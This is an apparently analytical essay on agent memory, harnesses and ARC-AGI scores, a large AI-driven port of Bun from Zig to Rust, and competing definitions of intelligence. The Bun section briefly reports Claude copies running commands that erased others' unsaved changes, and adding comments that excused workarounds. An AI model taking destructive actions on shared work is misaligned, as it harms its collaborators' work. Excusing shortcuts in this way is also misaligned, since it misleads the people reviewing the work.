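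The right score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But human testers could remember what they were thinking one move earlier, and a model cannot if the harness discards its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that are open to every user of a company's API, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different companies may make comparisons less fair.

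### Harnesses that also run code

When an agent can also run programs, it is much harder to tell how much storage contributed to its results. In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra had a sandbox for its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against the board. These files store what the agent has learned about the game, but they also do the search. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

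Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' own harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The Next Web mentions that the same model completed every level with an Nvidia harness. Strands is advertising its own product, and comparing two whole harnesses can't show what any one part contributed.

The Duck, which won a milestone prize for open-source agents, stays within its context window by continually discarding its oldest messages, according to ARC Prize. OpenAI blamed the same method for some of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble. But The Duck also keeps the state of the game in Python variables, much as Recursive Language Models hold a long prompt. Losing old messages probably does less harm when the important facts are stored elsewhere.

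### A tool that only records thoughts

Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, ran a cleaner experiment by removing a single scratchpad. They used DeepSeek V3.2, with its built-in reasoning turned off, on 400 public grid puzzles. Five agents look for patterns in the examples and write summaries. Five more read the summaries, and each writes a Python program for the rule. An interpreter tests the programs on the examples, and the system submits two answers. The scratchpad is a "think" tool that only records what the program-writing agents write to themselves.

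The system solved 57.5% of the puzzles with the tool and 51.75% without it. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 2.5 to 9 points, so the tool almost certainly helped. But the agents also wrote less without it, and the cost per puzzle fell from $0.25 to $0.17. Moghe and Chin say they can't tell whether the benefit comes from the extra tokens or from having a separate place to think. Spending the savings on more attempts without the tool would have made the comparison fairer.

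In a second version of the system, an agent whose program keeps failing can send out two new explorers with a message about the rules it has already rejected. This version solved 67.25%. The message is useful as a record of earlier search because it helps the explorers avoid rules that have already failed. But the new explorers also add computation, so the gain doesn't measure the value of the message alone.

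### Switching memory off

Some systems add a second agent that gives the working agent reminders. The reminders might help because they contain stored facts, or only because a second agent has looked at the problem. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tested this by removing the stored facts and keeping the reminders. In the full system, the second agent keeps a bank of facts about the user, tool results and unfinished goals, and decides when to step in. Without the bank, reminders still helped in some areas, especially telecom tasks, but they were less reliable, and on airline tasks the agent did worse than the baseline. This suggests that reminders can do harm when they aren't based on a stored record.

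Stored notes can also make an agent perform worse. Many agents rewrite their notes after every task to draw out general lessons. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which the benefit of continually rewritten notes rose and then fell, until the agent did worse than it would have with no memory. The survey attributes the harm to accumulated rewriting rather than to any single bad note, and warns that tests can miss the decline if they score only the current answer.

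Finding the harmful notes is difficult because several can contain the same error. Suppose two notes give a customer's old address. If a program removes one note at a time and reruns the task, the agent still reads the old address in the other, so neither note appears to be the cause. In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore judge how notes affect the task in combination. Their system fixed 82.3% of the tasks, 25.5 percentage points more than the one-at-a-time method. It hides the harmful notes only for the current task and leaves them in storage, which is sensible because a note that misleads the agent in one task may be useful in another.

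### Porting Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes porting its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for the port.

About 64 copies of Claude worked at once at the peak. They could not share a context window, so they coordinated mainly through files:

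- PORTING.md told each copy how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. Claude wrote it after Sumner had discussed the subject with it for about three hours.
- LIFETIMES.tsv recorded how long the program needs each piece of data in memory, which Rust requires programmers to spell out and Zig does not.
- Error files listed about 16,000 compiler errors, grouped by the part of the program they came from, and served as a to-do list.
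- The original Zig code and a test suite with over a million checks showed how the finished program should behave.

Shared storage also caused trouble about two minutes into the main run, when some copies used commands that set aside or erased others' unsaved changes. Sumner had Claude add a rule against these commands.

He also deliberately withheld information from some copies. Two reviewers checked each piece of work and received only the changed code, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. He thought that whoever writes code wants it accepted, so a reviewer should start without that context. Sharing less memory was probably an advantage here.

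A fact can get lost even after an agent has written it down, as happened when Claude ported part of Bun. Bun stores long file names in blocks whose size depends on the kind of list. The Claude that ported this code used a fixed size of 64 and left a comment saying that a later phase should put in the real value. The comment was in the right place, but the placeholder stayed in the merged code. The placeholder cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. This was one of 19 known regressions, all of which have since been fixed.

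The port passed the entire test suite on every platform before Sumner merged it. It cost around $165,000, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. This is strong evidence that such a system can complete a very large job. But he reports only one run, with no comparison, so it's unclear how much the files contributed. The model was new, the compiler and tests caught mistakes, two reviewers checked every change, and Sumner watched the work and corrected the process when it went wrong. The Zig code had also settled the program's design, so the agents had much less to plan than in a new project.

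A proper test of PORTING.md would be to port the same few hundred files twice, once with the guide and once without it, using the same model, reviewers and budget. Without the guide, copies of the model might still translate each file correctly, because they would have the Zig code, but make inconsistent choices across files.

### Remembering facts and getting better

Remembering a fact, such as the position of a control, is different from getting better at a kind of task, such as solving a new game faster after playing several others. The 2025 essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* compares a model without lasting memory to a person with severe amnesia, who could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn its subtleties. It likens retrieval to human memory of events, and further training of the network to learning a skill.

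A system can also store skills without changing the network. Voyager, a 2023 agent that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, saved each working program in a library with a description. When a new task looked similar, it fetched the program and could build on it. Its developers found that its progress tended to level off without the library. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a recent agent for ARC-AGI-3 that stores memories and skills separately. On each turn, the model can revise a memory, revise or run a skill, or take an action in the game.

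Learning general lessons in words seems harder. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents often benefit from the record of a single past episode, but don't reliably turn many episodes into lessons they can reuse. When agents working through a series of ARC puzzles could choose to keep, delete or merge their records, they mostly kept them, and did better than agents that had to merge. Keeping everything is only a temporary solution, though, because the records grow without limit and old episodes are hard to combine for a new problem.

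The Bun port improved as it went on. When copies of Claude began adding long comments to excuse workarounds, Sumner wrote a rule requiring the reviewers to reject them, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Because the rule came from Sumner, the episode is better evidence that the system can store and follow a lesson than that it can learn one.

Astra's scores also mostly measure learning within a single game, because the Standard harness carries notes between levels of a game but not between games. To test whether an agent gets better at such games in general, researchers would have to let it keep its notes across many games, then compare its score on new ones with that of a copy that starts without notes.

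## How much of intelligence these abilities make up

The results on planning, induction and search suggest a simple argument about language models and general intelligence:

1. Intelligence consists largely of induction, planning and search.
2. Language models with external storage do all three.
3. These systems therefore already do much of what intelligence requires.

Researchers define intelligence in several ways. Planning, induction and search make up nearly all of it under one definition and about a twentieth under another, so judging the argument requires knowing which definition it uses.

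### AIXI

AIXI gives the best support for the claim that intelligence is largely induction and planning. Marcus Hutter proposed it around 2000 as a mathematical description of an ideal agent. It uses Solomonoff induction to predict how the world will respond to each action, and then chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward, a number the agent receives after each action. In a simplified form, AIXI follows the plan π with the highest value of

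V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π)

The sum covers every program q that would have produced all the agent's observations so far, given its past actions. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(q, π) is the total reward the plan π would earn by some fixed time if q were the true description of the world. A plan can include choices that depend on what the agent observes along the way.

Suppose an agent has two levers. The first has always paid one coin, and the agent has never pulled the second. For simplicity, assume only two programs fit its experience. In the 10-bit program, the second lever pays nothing. In the 13-bit program, it pays six coins. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one.

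| Plan | Coins if the second lever pays nothing (weight 8) | Coins if it pays six (weight 1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pull left: first lever | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| One pull left: second lever | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Two pulls left: first lever twice | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Two pulls left: first lever, then second | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Two pulls left: second lever, then whichever pays more | 1 | 12 | 20 |

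The agent takes the safe coin when it has one pull left, but tries the unknown lever when it has two, because it can use what it learns to choose the next pull. Its beliefs about the levers are the same in both cases, so the difference in its choice comes entirely from planning.

The number of parts in a formula doesn't seem to show how hard each part is to build. Some people make this point in reply to others who conclude, from AIXI's two parts, that induction is about half of general intelligence and decision-making the other half. AIXI also avoids some of the hardest work by doing two things no real system can do. It compares every plan under every program, so it never has to judge which to try first, and it remembers its entire history, so it never has to decide what to write down.

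AIXI also uses induction in a very broad sense. Recognising a face, following speech and predicting where a ball will land all count, because each involves inferring a pattern from observations. In this sense, induction and planning plausibly make up nearly all of intelligence. But the evidence that language models can do induction comes mostly from number lists, word games and grid puzzles. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reported that the best models of the time did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. In AIXI's sense, making that judgement is as much induction as solving a grid puzzle. Newer models may do better, but the argument still uses a broad meaning of induction in its first step and a narrow one in its second.

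### Efficient learning and time

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. If one player reaches a given level at chess after 50 games and another needs 50 million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, even though they play equally well. A high score in planning or induction therefore shows little about a system's intelligence until we know how much practice went into it.

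Chollet has also said that language models can't solve novel problems. The 2024 essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* summarises his view as the claim that models only appear to reason because they can match new problems to the vast number they have seen. This is separate from his definition, since someone could accept the definition and still think that current models acquire some skills efficiently.

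Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, put the emphasis on time. They consider tasks in which a program can check any proposed answer, such as proving a theorem. A system that tries every possible answer will eventually solve any such task that has a solution, without having learned anything. What separates a good solver from a bad one is therefore how long it takes. Achille and Soatto start from an older result about a universal solver, which can handle any task of this kind:

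T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A(x)

T_A(x) is the time that the best specialised method A needs for problem x, T_U(x) is the time the universal solver needs, and ℓ(A) is the length of A's description in bits. If A takes 100 bits to describe, the universal solver may be slower by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If training has taught the solver most of A's components, so that it needs only 20 more bits to specify the method, the factor falls to about a million. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that the training data share with the solution, which in this example is 80 bits.

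They warn that a model with enough computing power and a way to check its answers could become a "savant" that solves problems by brute force and gains no insight it can use elsewhere. Its accuracy would keep rising while it learned less and less. They prefer to measure success per unit of time or computation. Their theorems cover only tasks with a checker, and they acknowledge that in most real problems a system also has to learn what counts as success.

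On this measure, the low cost of recent ARC solutions counts in the models' favour, but their planning results look worse. The classical planner Fast Downward was hundreds of times faster than an o1 model on disguised Blocksworld tasks, so it would rate as far more intelligent on those tasks. But it cannot work without a formal description of the task, and hardly anybody would call it more intelligent overall. Time is a sensible measure only across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, which brings it close to Chollet's definition.

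### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on human test scores, and gives each ability ten points.

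| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Induction and planning directly account for only five of the 100 points, with four for induction and one for planning. Both are scored as part of on-the-spot reasoning, and search has no separate score. GPT-5 got two points for induction and the one point for planning.

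The sample question for planning is also very easy by the standards of planning research, since it involves only three cities, which can be visited in six possible orders. It describes a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The stays add up to 16 days because each of the two flight days counts for both cities. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities, so London has to come in the middle. The traveller must also meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, so Bucharest comes last. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1–7, London on days 7–10 and Bucharest on days 10–14. Hendrycks and colleagues warn, however, that solving their examples is not enough to show that a system has the ability.

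Five points probably understate how much the two abilities matter, because the same paper says the ten abilities depend on one another. Advanced mathematics, in its example, also needs on-the-spot reasoning. The equal weights reward breadth, and the paper accepts that other weights could be reasonable.

AIXI describes the operations an ideal agent performs, while the list names areas in which a person can perform well, so the two are less opposed than they seem. Understanding a video, for example, would count as induction in AIXI and as visual processing on the list. Someone who prefers AIXI could treat most of the ten abilities as induction applied to different material, but would then have to show that models can perform induction on all of that material.

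Khoja, who co-wrote both *A Definition of AGI* and *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, thinks GPT-5 lost its points for induction mostly because of poor vision. On a visual pattern test, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text instead of images. In another experiment, an engineer enlarged ARC grids without changing their logic, and the models did much worse, though a person would hardly notice the difference. The high scores on ARC-AGI-2 since then are consistent with this explanation.

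In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later models would presumably score higher, but better reasoning alone couldn't raise the total much. If GPT-5 had received full marks for on-the-spot reasoning, it would have scored 60% instead of 57%.

The score also leaves out the transfer of abilities to new conditions, which Chollet considers most important. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the score measures only how many areas a system covers. A developer could in principle raise it by training separately for each area.

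Google DeepMind researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) have since published another list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They name ten faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and problem solving, and put planning under "executive functions". For each faculty, they propose to report the percentage of adults that a system outperforms, using a representative sample of those with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. They give no scores for real systems.

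### Zero for memory

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. The sample tests include recalling an address from earlier in the day, summarising the end of a novel draft from the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained that week.

A large context window can hold much of this information, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept it as a substitute. They call it a "capability contortion", in which one strong ability hides the lack of another. They object that long contexts are inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and can't hold what accumulates over days or weeks. They also argue that fetching documents from a database hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall the facts in its weights and has no memory that changes with experience. They suggest a module that keeps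 adjusting the weights.

The objections to context windows are sound but apply less well to files. The agents that ported Bun worked for 11 days, far longer than any context window could hold. A system with a file of notes could pass several of the sample tests, such as recalling an address. Whether it should get the points depends on whether the examiner is testing the network or the whole system. Files substitute less well for learning a skill, because agents often fail to turn a record of past episodes into better performance. Khoja and Hiscott expect that continual learning needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, and that ordinary engineering can close the other gaps.

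The conclusion that models do "much of" what intelligence requires also assumes that abilities add up, so that excellence in some can make up for having none of another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rejects this assumption and replaces the ordinary average of the ten scores with

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores as percentages. When p is 1, Mₚ is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest abilities matter more. With only two abilities, at 100% and 25%, Mₚ is 62.5% when p is 1, 50% as p approaches 0, and 40% when p is −1. Fourati's final score is the average of Mₚ for all values of p from −1 to 1, which is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

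The idea is reasonable, because a person who could form no new memories would struggle in most jobs however well they reasoned. The numbers are less convincing. A zero in any ability would make the result zero for every p of 0 or below, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, and the final score depends heavily on which one. If the replacement were 1%, GPT-5 would score about 36%. The measure is also extremely strict, since a system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would get only about 38%.

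Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% to 18%. Later models have passed 90% on that benchmark. If they still lack the long-term memory that the ten-ability test requires, they can't score above about 38% on Fourati's measure, so the earlier agreement was probably a coincidence.

### From universality to generality

The universality proofs can also be used to argue that models with storage have general intelligence. A system that can run any program can, in principle, represent any environment. If it also has a planning algorithm that works on any of these representations, it can act sensibly in a new environment given a description of the rules. Some people think this combination is general intelligence, and that a system either has it or doesn't.

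Suppose you had forgotten tic-tac-toe, reread the rules, and had an hour to think before playing an opponent that moves at random. You would probably win most games without practice. You could work out from the rules alone that the centre square lies on four lines, a corner on three and an edge on two, so the centre is a good place to start. A system that learns only from rewards would have to play to find this out.

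The main objection is that computers have been universal for decades, and programmers have often combined them with general planning algorithms without producing general intelligence. On this view, progress comes mostly from accumulating useful concepts, rules of thumb and specialised methods, each of which must be discovered. People's advantage over other animals may also come less from a special algorithm than from language and culture, which let each generation keep what earlier ones learned. Defenders of the algorithm answer that language is useful only to a mind that can already plan with new concepts. Evidence about AI systems is unlikely to settle that part of the dispute.

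The point about time seems decisive, however. The formula Achille and Soatto use shows how slow a universal solver can be when it knows nothing useful. Most of the difference between a hopeless solver and a good one comes from what it has learned. Universality can't explain that difference, since even a network with random weights can be universal.

The tic-tac-toe example suggests a good test, and language models have been given a similar one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on disguised planning tasks, even in domains it never recognised, is fairly good evidence that it can plan from a description of unfamiliar rules.

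Performance on the disguised tasks seems to rise gradually across models, without a sharp threshold. GPT-4.1 solved none of the tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 scored between GPT-4.1 and Gemini. An ability that a system either has or lacks shouldn't grow this gradually, although a model could cross a threshold first and become more reliable later.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* treats generality as a matter of degree. It defines general reasoning as careful, step-by-step thinking that also works in novel situations. In 2024, its author was unsure whether models had this ability, and considered their failures on disguised Blocksworld, trip planning and ARC puzzles the best evidence against it. The author suggested that if GPT-5 were not much better at such tasks, the arguments of Chollet and Kambhampati would be stronger. The author later added that o1-preview's results on Blocksworld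 should move people significantly towards the view that models can reason generally. Scores since then also support that view.

The essay also mentions a simpler explanation for many failures: models reason well enough, but small errors add up over many steps, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi.

### The model as one part of a larger system

In a more modest version of the argument, the language model is one part of a larger system. Researchers in psychology and computer science have long built "cognitive architectures", programs that imitate the organisation of the human mind. ACT-R, for example, has separate parts for memory, perception and goals, and a central part that selects the next step. A language model could replace the central part, and ordinary software could supply the others. Since these abilities support one another in people (remembering a failed attempt helps with the next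 plan), the combined system might be far more capable than the model alone.

In 2023, early programs such as AutoGPT put a language model in a loop with goals, notes and web searches. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* calls the results underwhelming and suggests that the models' difficulty with planning and novelty may have been to blame. Similar agents now complete very large programming jobs. Better tools and harnesses account for some of the improvement, but the stronger models probably matter most. Memory and a loop evidently can't make up for a model that plans poorly. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games through the same Standard harness, Astra scored about eight times higher.

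Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. They argue that the parts of modern systems are hard to separate, that companies often keep them secret, and that the bare model's score doesn't predict how the product will perform. One drawback they acknowledge is that a model would seem to become more intelligent whenever somebody improved its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

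Their protocol offers a partial answer, because the people in the comparison group must have the same tools as the AI system, including notes if the system can use them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how much of the system's result is due to the model. The protocol also avoids holding models to a standard that people don't meet. The *Timeline Crux* essay points out that hardly anyone can play seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe in their head, though the rules are simple.

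### A notebook as part of the mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a notebook can be more than a tool, because part of a person's memory can be outside their head. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga. If Inga knew the address before she thought about it, then Otto also knew it before he opened the notebook.

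Clark and Chalmers don't think that every object a person uses becomes part of the mind. They count Otto's notebook because he always has it with him, regularly relies on it, can easily get at the information in it, and trusts that information automatically. They also suggest, less firmly, that he must have accepted the information at some earlier time.

A language model's scratchpad meets these conditions well, because it is always in the context window and the model can read it at every step. In one respect it has a stronger claim than Otto's notebook. Otto would still have some memory without his notebook, while the model carries over almost nothing else from one forward pass to the next. External memory has a weaker claim, because a harness may fail to fetch the right note and agents, unlike Otto, often ignore a correct note that is in front of them.

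In the best-known objection, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. A mathematician may need a pencil to solve a problem, but the pencil doesn't do the thinking. Likewise, Otto's notebook only stores marks, which he has to read and understand. Applied to a language model, the objection is that a file contains only text until the network interprets it, so the intelligence belongs to the network.

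The objection is a strong one against crediting the file with intelligence, but it doesn't show that the network would be just as capable without the file. Storage in the brain doesn't reason by itself either. A defender of Clark and Chalmers can say that the whole system remembers and plans, and that neither part would do so alone. When a task needs both the network and the notes, there is no correct way to divide credit for the result between them in percentages.

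To decide who deserves credit, it seems more useful to ask who wrote the notes. Otto filled his notebook himself. Astra also wrote its own notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games, from experiments it had chosen, so the model and its notes can fairly share the credit for working out the rules. But in the million-move Tower of Hanoi, people had put the method for choosing each move in the prompt, so the strategy came from them even if the prompt counts as part of the system's mind.
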